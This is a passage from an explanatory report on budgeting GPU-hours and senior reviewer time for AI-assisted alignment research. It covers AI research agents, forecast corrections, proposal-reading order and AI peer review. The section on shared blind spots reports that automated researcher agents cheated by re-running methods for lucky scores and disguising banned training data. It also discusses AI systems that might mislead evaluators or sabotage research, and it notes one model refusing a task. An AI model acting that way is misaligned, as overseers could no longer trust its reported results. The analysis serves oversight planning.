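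Jaffe and Sherburn combine figures across runs and tasks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root. A model that is four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another gets 1, whereas an ordinary average would give 2.1. Their figure for a strong model is partly indirect, because they compare the model with an earlier one, Opus 5.0, and then convert the result into expert units.

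| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result, with experts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is the only model in this table whose interval lies entirely above the experts. Its advantage is mostly speed, since its final results are only 14 per cent better on a scale where a naive solution scores 0. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), and doubled every 14 months before that. Final results have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period.

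An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average and an expert run $9,123, about 32 times as much. Salaries account for almost all of that gap, since the GPU cost about $100 in either case at the assumed price of $2.50 an hour. The thirtyfold difference matters to a team short of money, but for a team short of GPU-hours the relevant figure is 2.3.

A team short of GPU time might also pay for more model reasoning to save it. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It became 1.38 times as efficient with the GPU and cost 53 per cent more in total. The interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain.

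Suppose an expert would need 20,000 GPU-hours for a search like those in *TasteVal*. Dividing by 2.3 gives about 8,700, but the ends of the interval give 4,600 and 17,400. The lower forecasts also assume that tasks are easy to verify, run on one chip, and come with a reliable score after each experiment. Alignment projects often lack these conditions. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant. The experts had kept their scores, so 0.54 is a lower bound on the model's multiplier relative to experts who also lacked them.

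Several other limits affect the figure. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven barely changed its result. The models had little help from specially designed tools and a far smaller budget than the experts, so a better-funded model might do better. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, while in the strongest human runs the experts first measured how much results varied between seeds. None of the submissions Jaffe and Sherburn labelled, from models or humans, contained a component new to the literature.

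### Designing experiments and choosing problems

Most models did little better than guessing on *TASTE*, which seems to conflict with these results, but the tasks differ. *TasteVal* sets a problem and asks how to make progress on it, whereas *TASTE* asks which of two proposals is better. In many of the *TASTE* pairs, the two proposals also address different questions.

Feedback accounts for much of the difference. A *TasteVal* researcher can test a bad idea, see the score fall, and try something else. The strongest models propose more than 20 experiments per run. A model judging proposals gets only one attempt and never sees a result.

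Both findings can therefore be true. Together they suggest that a team can let a strong model design the experiments, which reduces the GPU-hours in the denominator, while people continue to estimate the value of answering the question. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that *TasteVal* does not cover choosing problems worth solving.

### How agents plan within a budget

An AI agent can also write the forecast. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents for research proposals on 100 topics within a budget of four A100 chips, 200 GPU-hours, $200 of credit for AI models, eight weeks and 40 hours of human labelling. Each proposal had to include a resource plan, and an AI judge checked whether the full programme would fit the budget, including baselines and ablations (repeat experiments with one component removed).

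The estimate for one proposal, on protecting AI models that use software tools, was 175 GPU-hours against a limit of 200. Nobody ran the project, so the estimate is untested, and a 15 per cent overrun would exceed the limit.

The hours in a proposal partly reflect how many the proposer thinks are available. Zhou and colleagues also changed the budget while keeping the topic fixed. When allowed 2,000 GPU-hours, the same agent claimed 740 for the tool-use topic and allocated them to more tests of much the same plan. For robot control and interpretability, which needed more computing, it claimed 1,400 and 1,850 hours respectively and proposed more ambitious experiments.

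A team should ask for the version that would answer the question in the fewest GPU-hours, and rank any extension separately. Suppose a 175-hour version is worth 20 points and a 740-hour version is worth 26. The first produces 11.4 points per hundred GPU-hours. The extra 565 hours add 6 points, or about 1.1 per hundred, and the extension should be ranked against the rest of the queue at that rate.

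Planning also uses compute. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a tree of research plans and decides whether to develop a new plan or test an existing one. Both activities draw on the same token budget, and planning took 38 per cent of the tokens. The agent spreads its attempts widely at first and concentrates on the best plans as the budget runs down. A plan that looks twice as good as another is twice as likely to be chosen at the start, four times as likely with half the budget left, and sixteen times as likely with a quarter left.

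The planning appears to save experiments. On 12 AI research tasks, the planning agent scored 0.774 on average with 13 attempts, against 0.702 with 27 for a simpler agent that keeps refining a single line of work. Each agent ran only one search per task, and one task accounts for much of the gain. Without it, the scores are 0.753 and 0.727. In three repeated searches on each of six optimisation tasks, the scores were almost identical, but the planning agent needed about 22 attempts instead of 28. Yu and colleagues matched the agents on tokens, not GPU-hours, so the saving in GPU-hours depends on how much computing each attempt needs. If every attempt trains a model, using 38 per cent of the tokens on planning could be worthwhile.

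Agents can also use too many tokens refining proposals before anyone ranks them. Zhang (2026), in *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, gave a small language model a pool of 16 rough ideas on each of ten topics. Reranking the rough ideas produced none that met the standard for a strong idea. Refining every idea in the final set produced 21.8 strong, distinct ideas on average, at 5,387 tokens each. Refining only four ideas per topic, selected for quality and variety, produced 23.7 at 4,492 tokens each. Even refining a random four did slightly better than refining them all. The same small model wrote and judged the ideas, so these results are evidence about how many tokens refinement takes, but not much evidence about whether the projects would have worked.

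### Correcting forecasts with past overruns

A team can use records of finished projects to correct new forecasts. For each finished project, it divides the GPU-hours used by the GPU-hours forecast. Suppose ten projects have ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.5 and 4.0. The median is 1.4, but the mean is 1.7 because a few projects overran badly. If the projects were of similar size, the mean is the right correction for the ranking, since the team has to supply the hours for overruns too. A new forecast of 10,000 GPU-hours then becomes 17,000. If the sizes varied a lot, the team should instead divide total hours used by total hours forecast, so that a tiny project with a huge overrun doesn't dominate the result.

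Applying the same correction to every proposal doesn't change their ranking, but it changes how many fit in the budget. In the earlier example, D, B, C and E exactly filled the budget of 62 thousand GPU-hours. If their estimates were multiplied by 1.7, they would need about 105 thousand. E would no longer fit, and the planned value would fall from 130 points to 94.

The ranking changes if some kinds of project overrun more than others. For example, replications may use about as many GPU-hours as forecast, while new training methods use twice as many. If the team has only three or four past projects of a kind, it should move their average overrun part of the way towards the average for all projects, as it does with noisy estimates of value.

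The records must include abandoned projects, which used GPU-hours even if they never produced a result. They should also include projects the team selected through the same ranking, because those will tend to exceed their forecasts by more than the queue as a whole would have. A proposal with an unrealistically low forecast is more likely to reach the top of the list, so the optimizer's curse affects the denominator as well.

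### Expected value over expected cost

When a team is unsure how many GPU-hours a proposal will use, it can calculate value per GPU-hour in two ways. It can divide the expected value by the expected GPU-hours, or it can work out the ratio for each possible number of GPU-hours and average the ratios. The two results can differ greatly, and the first method is usually the right one.

Suppose a steady project is worth 20 points and always needs 10 thousand GPU-hours, which gives 2 points per thousand. An uncertain project is also worth 20 points but needs either 2 thousand or 30 thousand, with equal probability. Its ratio is either 10 or 0.67, and ranking by the average of 5.3 would put it first. But its expected use is 16 thousand GPU-hours, so its expected value divided by its expected use is only 1.25 points per thousand, less than the steady project's 2.

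The right figure is 1.25 points per thousand GPU-hours because 100 of the uncertain projects would produce 2,000 points and use about 1.6 million GPU-hours. Running 100 of the steady projects would produce the same 2,000 points with 1 million. Averaging the ratios gives the wrong figure because it weights the low-use and high-use cases equally, although the high-use case takes fifteen times as many hours.

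The average of the ratios from separate runs is close to the ratio of the averages when resource use and yields vary little. Zhang's figure of 4,492 tokens per strong idea appears to be an average of per-run ratios. Dividing the average total of 105,200 tokens by the average of 23.7 ideas gives about 4,440.

The estimate of a proposal's GPU-hours should account for the chance that the work stops early. If a pilot needs 1 thousand GPU-hours and has a one in five chance of leading to a main study that needs another 19 thousand, the expected total is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8 thousand GPU-hours. Counting the full 20 thousand would penalize the proposal too much, because its expected value already accounts for the four in five chance that the main study never happens.

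The averages are less reliable when the budget covers only a few projects. A team with 20 thousand GPU-hours left has a 50% chance of running out before it finishes the uncertain project. If half-finished work is worth nothing, the project's expected value is 10 points, while the same hours would be enough for two steady projects worth 40 points in total.

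## Counting and rationing senior reviewer time

A cluster keeps its own record of GPU-hours, but a senior researcher's hours leave no trace unless somebody writes them down. Those hours go on reading proposals, steering the projects that go ahead, and checking results. The totals for the five proposals might break down like this:

| Proposal | Reading | Steering | Checking | Total reviewer hours |
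|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large training run | 1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| B: red-teaming sweep | 1 | 14 | 25 | 40 |
| C: interpretability replication | 1 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| D: conceptual safety argument | 2 | 16 | 30 | 48 |
| E: monitor benchmark | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |

By the time the team ranks these five proposals, it has already spent 6 hours reading them. Like GPU-hours already used, those hours no longer count, so only steering and checking belong in the denominator. Leaving out reading time barely affects these five, but it can reorder small proposals. Suppose one proposal is worth 6 points and needs an hour of reading and an hour of steering and checking, while another is worth 20 points and needs an hour of reading and five hours of steering and checking. Before anyone reads them, the second ranks higher, at 3.3 points per hour against 3. Once both have been read, the first ranks higher, at 6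 points per hour against 4.

Rejected proposals use up reading time too. If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each proposal and accepts one in five, each accepted project requires 100 minutes of reading. If AI research agents write the proposals and only one in fifty is good enough, each accepted project requires nearly 17 hours of reading, which is more than A, C or E needs in total.

Astronomers faced this problem long before AI agents did. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) describes 113 applications for telescope time that Merrifield had to review. Spending 15 minutes assessing each one and five writing it up would take a full working week, plus several days of meetings. A team with 77 reviewer hours would have about 39 left after assessing and writing up that many proposals. That is enough for A, C and E, worth 126 points, but not for B as well, so reviewing the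 pile would be worthwhile only if it contained projects good enough to make up the missing 40 points.

### How checkable the output is

Checking time varies much more than reading time, because some results are far easier to judge than others. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a clear metric improved. In "normal science", they check whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor proofs can settle the question by the time someone has to judge the work, so people can only think and argue about it.

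The category depends on how people can test the work, whatever kind of thinking produced it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but others could check its predictions and mathematics, so Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research. In alignment, lowering a model's rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is number-go-up work, tracing the circuits inside a model is normal science, and threat models and overall safety cases are mostly conceptual. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, since disagreements in philosophy and futurism tend to persist.

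With a good metric, senior people do most of their checking once, when they choose and test the metric. Someone has to check the design and interpretation of each experiment. For a conceptual argument like D, a reviewer may have to rebuild all of it to find the weak step, and a second reviewer may still disagree.

Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. You can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims, or by looking at its authors' reputations and the peer review it went through. Judging the process could save many reviewer hours. If a team spends 40 hours studying how reliable an agent is and then relies on that study for 200 results, that comes to 12 minutes of reviewing per result. This works only if the agent's behaviour on work people can check predicts its behaviour on work they can't, so it would fail with an AI that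 deliberately misleads its evaluators.

When people read a colleague's paper, they take into account that the colleague was probably trying to get it right, which they usually have good reason to believe. They have less reason to assume that about an AI system, so the same paper may take longer to check if an AI system wrote it.

Dividing value by reviewer hours will therefore favour measurable work. D would have to be worth 48 points, twice its estimate, to tie with B. This ranking is right if the value estimate is right, so the case for hard-to-check research has to be made in that estimate. Cutting D's checking hours to improve its ratio would be a mistake, because much of an argument's value comes from other people being able to rely on it.

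Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to require conceptual work, but is cautiously optimistic that empirical work can do most of what it takes to build AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. Empirical projects can also reduce the reviewer time needed for later checking. For example, a project could test whether a debate between two AI systems helps a non-expert reach an answer that experts already know. A team short of reviewer hours should count the time saved as part of such a project's value.

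### A case where checking is cheap

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, shows how far a good metric can reduce the senior time per idea. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures in small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

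For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. Before each training run, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the paper so the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result. A separate program then tested the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one that training had closed, so an improvement from 0.6 to 0.8 scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which falls to zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve.

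The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues then tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method improved on the untrained model for all ten failures. They also tested one method per failure with Petri, an automated audit that generates new scenarios over several turns of conversation, and these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

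The human comparison covered seven of the ten failures. The 28 researchers averaged 2.5 years of technical safety experience and submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The average was 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had passed the ability check and scored above zero.

The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues point out. The researchers never saw their ideas tested and couldn't revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods and so partly reflects luck. But agents can save a team reviewer hours even if the comparison is uneven. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher, and needed little steering, since human starting ideas didn't improve its results.

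Building the benchmarks still took human work. People read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark before admitting it. If a failure has five benchmarks and each item takes two minutes to read, the reading takes a little over eight hours, or about three minutes for each of the 150 methods. A conceptual project has no comparable way to spread out the human time it needs.

Getting the benchmarks wrong would waste most of the saving. When the agents optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on it, but the same method closed only 2.0 per cent of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap on a third by 11.9 per cent. The ability check was also fairly loose, as it would have caught only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five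 of them.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This raised the model's alignment score on the audit to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent of the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. So the approach can work on larger models, but only for failures that people can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures may have no benchmark, and some may appear only during agentic work lasting days.

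### Which proposals to read first

A team with more proposals than it can read has to choose which to read before it knows what they are worth. It may have only a title, a summary and a rough idea of how often such proposals turn out well. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). In his version, a searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it. The searcher can open them in any order and stop at any time, but keeps only one prize.

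Let X be a proposal's uncertain value and c the cost of reading it, in points. If a reviewer hour is worth 2 points elsewhere, a two-hour reading costs 4. Now imagine that the team already has a proposal worth z. Reading another helps only if it turns out to be worth more than z, and the gain is then X − z. The reservation price is the z at which the expected gain just covers the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

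Weitzman's rule is to read the proposal with the highest reservation price next, and to stop once the best proposal found is worth more than the reservation price of every unread one.

For a proposal worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, the equation becomes p(R − z) = c, so z = R − c/p. Suppose the reading cost is 4. For a proposal with a 20 per cent chance of 100 points, the reservation price is 100 − 4/0.2 = 80. For one with a 50 per cent chance of 60 points, it is 60 − 4/0.5 = 52. The team should read the proposal with the 20 per cent chance first, although its expected value is 20 points and the other's is 30.

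The order matters because the team can stop reading after a good find. If it starts with the long shot and finds 100 points, it doesn't need to read the safer proposal. If it starts with the safer one and finds 60 points, it should still read the long shot, because 60 is below 80. Starting with the long shot therefore saves a reading 20 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 points and raises the expected result from 36 to 36.8.

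That gain is modest, as it is in Weitzman's own example. One technology costs 15 to develop and will save either 55 or 100, with equal probability. Another costs 20 and has a 20 per cent chance of saving 240. The first looks better on most ordinary measures, but its reservation price is 70, against 140 for the second. Ignoring delays, starting with the second gives an expected net saving of 78, against 75 for the other order. A team may lose little by ignoring Weitzman's rule, but if it always reads the proposals with the highest expected value first, it will keep putting off the ones most likely to make further reading unnecessary.

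The value of a proposal's bad outcomes doesn't affect its reservation price as long as that value stays below the price. The long shot would still have a reservation price of 80 if its failures were worth 50 points instead of nothing.

### Choosing several, and reading only some

Research teams usually choose more than one project, which breaks the assumption that the searcher keeps a single prize. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) describes a later proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that helps here by capping each possible value at the proposal's reservation price. The long shot then becomes a 20 per cent chance of 80, and the safer proposal a 50 per cent chance of 52. The average of the larger capped value is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 52 = 36.8. Weitzman's rule achieves this average, and no plan can do better.

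If the team has room for k projects of equal size, then by the same argument no plan can achieve more than the average sum of the k highest capped values. The team reaches that limit if it keeps reading in order of reservation price, accepts a proposal once its value is higher than the reservation price of every unread proposal, and stops after accepting k.

Projects of different sizes are harder to rank. *Online Pandora's Boxes and Bandits* (2019) studies versions of the Pandora's box problem in which each prize has a weight and the total weight must stay within a limit, as in the knapsack problem. *A more general Pandora’s rule?* (2015) finds that when the payoff depends on all the prizes, a rule like Pandora's is optimal for every set of costs and probabilities only if the payoff has a special form.

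A fixed limit on the number of readings also causes problems for the rule. If the team could read only one of the two proposals above, it should choose the safer one, which is worth 26 points after deducting the value of the reviewer's time, against 16 for the long shot. Weitzman notes that the rule can't determine which boxes to open under such a limit, though it gives the right order once somebody has picked them. *The Price of Information in Combinatorial Optimization* (2017) offers a method for this case, but it guarantees only at least a sixth of the best possible result, which is of little use to a manager. Deducting the value of each reviewer hour is more practical than setting a limit, because the team then stops reading when those hours would do more good elsewhere.

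Reviewers can also skim first. Beyhaghi and Cai report that Weitzman's rule extends to inspection in stages if the team must complete every stage before accepting a proposal. After each stage, the proposal gets a new reservation price, and the team continues with the proposal that has the highest price. Reviewers could spend two minutes on the summary to decide whether to spend 20 on the full text.

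Some proposals don't need a full reading. If a project must be worth 30 points to be accepted, and the team is confident that a routine replication is worth between 40 and 50, reading it closely wouldn't change the decision. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that letting a searcher take a box unopened, which here means accepting a proposal unread, can change both the best order and the point at which to stop. The best plan is hard to compute under this option, but when the team wants only one proposal, deciding in advance which ones it would accept unread can achieve at least 80 per cent of the best result.

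All of this assumes that reading a proposal shows what it is worth. Experienced reviewers often disagree, so a reading usually gives only a noisy estimate, and X should be the team's adjusted estimate after reading. Suppose the true values of proposals in a queue are normally distributed with a mean of 40 points and a standard deviation of 20, and a project must be worth at least 50 points to be accepted. A perfectly accurate reading then adds 4.0 points on average by identifying projects above that threshold. A reading with a reliability of 0.3 adds about 1.1 points, and one with a reliability of 0.09 adds only about 0.1. If a 15-minute reading takes reviewer time worth half a point, it is worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the last. When reviewers are that unreliable, the team would do better to improve its criteria or pick at random among proposals that pass a quick screen.

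### Limiting what arrives

Reading order doesn't help much if proposals arrive faster than anyone can read even their summaries. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced several limits for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* notes that the conference had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 or more. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, had tripled in a year to 60,000.

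STOC's *Call for Papers* allows each author at most five submissions, requires every listed author to be human and responsible for the work, and makes the papers public. Despite the cap, STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions, about twice the earlier number. A limit per author doesn't restrict the number of authors, though the total might have been higher without the cap.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The requirement takes much more of authors' time than of reviewers', which is useful when AI has made papers easy to produce. A poor talk suggests that the authors don't understand their work, but it doesn't prove that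 the work is wrong, so this filter will lose some correct results.

ICLR set looser limits, allowing each author up to 20 papers, but at most one whose authors have never published at a major machine learning venue. If an author is still over a limit at the deadline, the organisers reject the excess papers at random. Authors therefore have a strong reason to choose their best papers themselves, which takes no reviewer time. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health similarly capped grant applications at six per principal investigator per calendar year.

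Inside a research organisation, a cap makes the maximum reading load predictable. If ten researchers can each submit five proposals a quarter, and each takes 20 minutes to read, the total can't exceed 17 hours a quarter. The cap has to apply to people, since anyone can start another agent. Each agent-written proposal would then need a human sponsor, who would use one of their five places on it and so have a reason to sort through the agent's other ideas first.

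### Making applicants do the reading

Merrifield and Saari proposed spreading the work of reviewing applications for telescope time among the applicants. Each applicant ranks a few competing applications, and anyone who doesn't loses their own place in the competition. A program then combines the rankings. On a list of m applications, the top one gets m − 1 points and the last gets none.

Applicants might be tempted to mark down their rivals, so Merrifield and Saari asked them to predict the community's ranking, and suggested moving an applicant's own proposal a few places up the final list if the prediction was good. In their simulation of 100 applications, even a careful referee couldn't tell apart proposals within ten places of each other. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the combined list had errors of about ten places.

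Because the scheme rewards agreement, a reviewer who sees merit in a strange proposal but expects others to miss it does better by going along with them. This works against the long shots that the team would read first under Weitzman's rule, so an organisation that copies the scheme should probably reward careful comments instead of agreement.

Trials of distributed peer review have gone reasonably well. *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* (Singh Chawla, 2020) reports on a trial at the European Southern Observatory in which 167 applicants each reviewed eight proposals and agreed with one another about as often as members of the usual panels did. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (2020) notes that applicants must do more reviewing for each extra proposal they submit, which also discourages them from submitting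 too many.

The largest test comes from ALMA, a radio telescope array in Chile, which moved most of its proposals to this system in 2021. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared more than 20,000 proposals from before and after the change. The overall patterns in the rankings were largely the same, although reviewers disagreed widely about individual proposals under both systems. ALMA began hiding applicants' identities at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either change.

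The change spread the work without reducing it. In the last year of full panel review, 158 reviewers wrote 10,702 reviews, or about 68 each. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931, or about 14 each. This can still help an organisation short of senior time, because many of the new reviewers are junior. Reviewers rated 10 per cent of the written reviews from 2025 as low quality, and the ratings didn't depend on reviewers' career stage.

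When agents write the proposals, the number of human reviewers no longer grows with the number of proposals, so either each sponsor has to read more or the agents have to review one another.

### How much AI reviewers can take over

AI reviews of finished papers are now very good. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 124 drafts. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays carefully chosen experts to review papers before submission to journals, and the AI reviews came from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, compared the reviews without being told who wrote them, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews scored better on every measure and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews.

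That comparison is about the quality of the comments. King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, and helping an author revise is a different task from deciding whether a lab can rely on a result.

Tests of error detection are closer to that second task. Google's Deep Review checks manuscripts for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims. Torres (2026), in *No. 030*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, reports a test of Deep Review's predecessor on 26 papers with only 29 known errors in total. The system found 26 of the errors (89.7 per cent), while a single prompt to Gemini found 16 (55.2 per cent). Users also reported that the system had challenged some correct proofs.

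The choice of model and the wording of the request can make a large difference to the results of an AI review. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, describes a November 2026 benchmark of 357 errors deliberately inserted into real astrophysics and machine learning papers. Given the same papers and prompts, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. In another experiment, telling models that a manuscript had already been revised once raised their acceptance rate from 4 to 18 per cent, and one model's from 15.5 to 68.5 per cent.

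Invalid comments in an AI review use up the senior reviewer time that the review should save. On a test set of 78 papers, CMU's Paper Reviewer makes 4.7 comments per paper, and 95.5 per cent of them are valid. Two other public tools make 11.1 and 18.6 comments per paper, of which about 60 and 58 per cent are valid. If a senior researcher needs ten minutes to dismiss each invalid comment, Paper Reviewer wastes about two minutes per paper and the other tools waste about 45 and 79 minutes.

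Authors can do some of that sorting before a senior person sees the work. STOC 2026 offered authors a Gemini-based check for mathematical rigour and didn't show the reports to its committee. An organisation could require a similar check and have the project team answer every comment before asking for a senior reviewer's time.

AI review therefore saves reviewers time mainly on checking finished work for errors. It helps less with reading proposals, since even the best model in *TASTE* matched the experts' preference only 60 per cent of the time.

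### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistakes

Detection rates from these tests can be too optimistic for agent-written research, because the tests use human papers or errors that researchers planted. A model that writes a paper has already had a chance to fix the mistakes it can recognise, so another copy of the model would probably miss the ones that remain.

Suppose agents produce 100 results, 20 of them seriously flawed, and the AI reviewer never rejects a sound one. If it catches 90 per cent of the flaws, it passes 82 results, of which 2 are flawed. If it shares the author's blind spots and catches only half, it passes 90, of which 10 are flawed. The team would see fewer rejections and might conclude that the agents had improved.

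Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different flaws. If the first reviewer leaves an expected 2 flaws, a second that independently catches 90 per cent of them would cut that number to 0.2, but a second copy of the first reviewer might catch none of them.

The automated researchers had this weakness because the monitor that approved their code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote the methods. A separate scan after the runs, with Opus 4.8 confirming each case, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of the 39 cases were re-runs of the same method to get a lucky score, and some were attempts to disguise banned training data. None became a reported method. If the monitor misses the same problems as the agents, 39 is an undercount, but the benchmarks and the unseen test limited the damage because they didn't depend on the monitor's judgment. A conceptual argument can't be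 checked that way. An AI system might also sabotage research on purpose, a possibility Carlsmith discusses at length, and a copy of that system would be a poor choice to look for the sabotage.

Using an AI reviewer from another developer should help, though models trained on similar text may still share some errors. To find out how many get through, a senior researcher has to check a random sample of the results that the AI reviewer passed. If 20 checks find no serious flaw, the flaw rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. It takes 59 such checks to bring that limit below 5 per cent. At five hours each, they would use nearly four times the team's 77 reviewer hours. The team can spread the checks over several quarters, but the early ones become less informative whenever it changes the model that writes or reviews the research.

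## Projects that overlap, compete or depend on one another

The calculations so far add up the values of separate proposals, which works only if each project is worth the same whatever else the team runs. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 100 points, that solving it a second time is worth nothing, and that two proposals each have a 30 per cent chance of solving it. Each proposal on its own is worth 30 points. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent, so the pair is worth 51 points rather than 60, and the second attempt adds only 21. If the two attempts always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing.

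The marginal value of a project is what it adds, given everything already chosen. If f(S) is the value of a set of projects S, the marginal value of project j is

f(S together with j) − f(S).

The team should divide a project's marginal value, not its separate score, by its use of the scarcest resource. Suppose the team has 20 reviewer hours and three possible projects that need 10 hours each. Two are overlapping attempts, worth 30 points if the team runs one and 51 if it runs both. The third is unrelated and worth 24 points. Ranking by separate scores would lead the team to run both attempts and get 51 points, while ranking by marginal value would lead it to run one attempt and the unrelated project and get 54.

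People find it hard to put a number on a correlation, but easier to estimate how likely the second attempt would be to succeed if the first had failed. The second attempt adds 100 × 0.7 × that probability. An estimate of 30 per cent means the outcomes are independent and gives 21 points, while 15 per cent gives 10.5. The estimate should be low if both attempts rely on the same dataset or the same guess about how models work.

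Overlap is a particular risk when AI models write the proposals. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku for one research direction for each of 24 researchers. Four researchers received near-duplicates, in two pairs, both about uncertainty in clinical image analysis. For a larger group of 95, they generated several directions per researcher and chose among them one at a time, subtracting a penalty for similarity to the closest direction already chosen. Compared with taking each researcher's best match, this reduced the similarity between nearest neighbours from 0.663 to 0.608 and kept 99.9 per cent of the score for how well directions suited their researchers.

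Avoiding duplicates may therefore do little harm when a queue has many good proposals. However, a language model scored the matches, and nobody ran the projects. Similar wording also doesn't reliably show whether projects will fail together, because two proposals can share an assumption but describe it in different words.

### Diminishing returns

A third independent attempt at the problem adds 14.7 points and a fourth adds 10.3. A value function with such diminishing returns is called submodular, meaning that a project never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds only the area that existing sensors don't cover, and that area can only shrink as more sensors are placed.

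Adding other attempts at the same problem never increases what a given attempt contributes, however their outcomes are correlated. Suppose the facts could turn out in 100 equally likely ways, and each attempt succeeds in some of them. An attempt helps only in the cases where all the others fail, and adding more attempts never increases the number of those cases.

A natural method is to choose the project with the highest marginal value per unit, recalculate the marginal values of the rest, and repeat. If returns diminish, all projects are the same size and the team can run k of them, this greedy rule achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible total. At any stage, adding all the projects in the best plan would close the whole gap between the current total and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those k projects alone would close at least 1/k of the gap, and the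 greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps, at most about 37 per cent of the original gap remains.

The guarantee is higher when projects overlap less. If every project keeps at least 70 per cent of the value it would have alone when the team also runs all the others, as the two attempts do, a formula in Dutta and colleagues gives a guarantee of 86 per cent instead of 63.

When projects differ in size, a trivial project can again shut out a large one, so the greedy rule alone can do arbitrarily badly. Taking the better of the greedy selection and the best single project helps again, but the guarantee is lower than the one half that applies when values add up. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, proved that this guarantee is about 0.429 and that no analysis of the rule can improve on that figure.

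In the paper's worst case for ranking by value per unit, the best plan has two large projects that each need about 46 per cent of the budget, plus a small one. The queue also contains many projects that need little of the budget, each of which duplicates a small part of that plan at slightly better value per unit. Under the ranking, these are funded first until neither large project fits, and the final set is worth no more than one large project. A research team could make this mistake by approving dozens of quick agent-written experiments that each answer a small part of what two big studies would settle.

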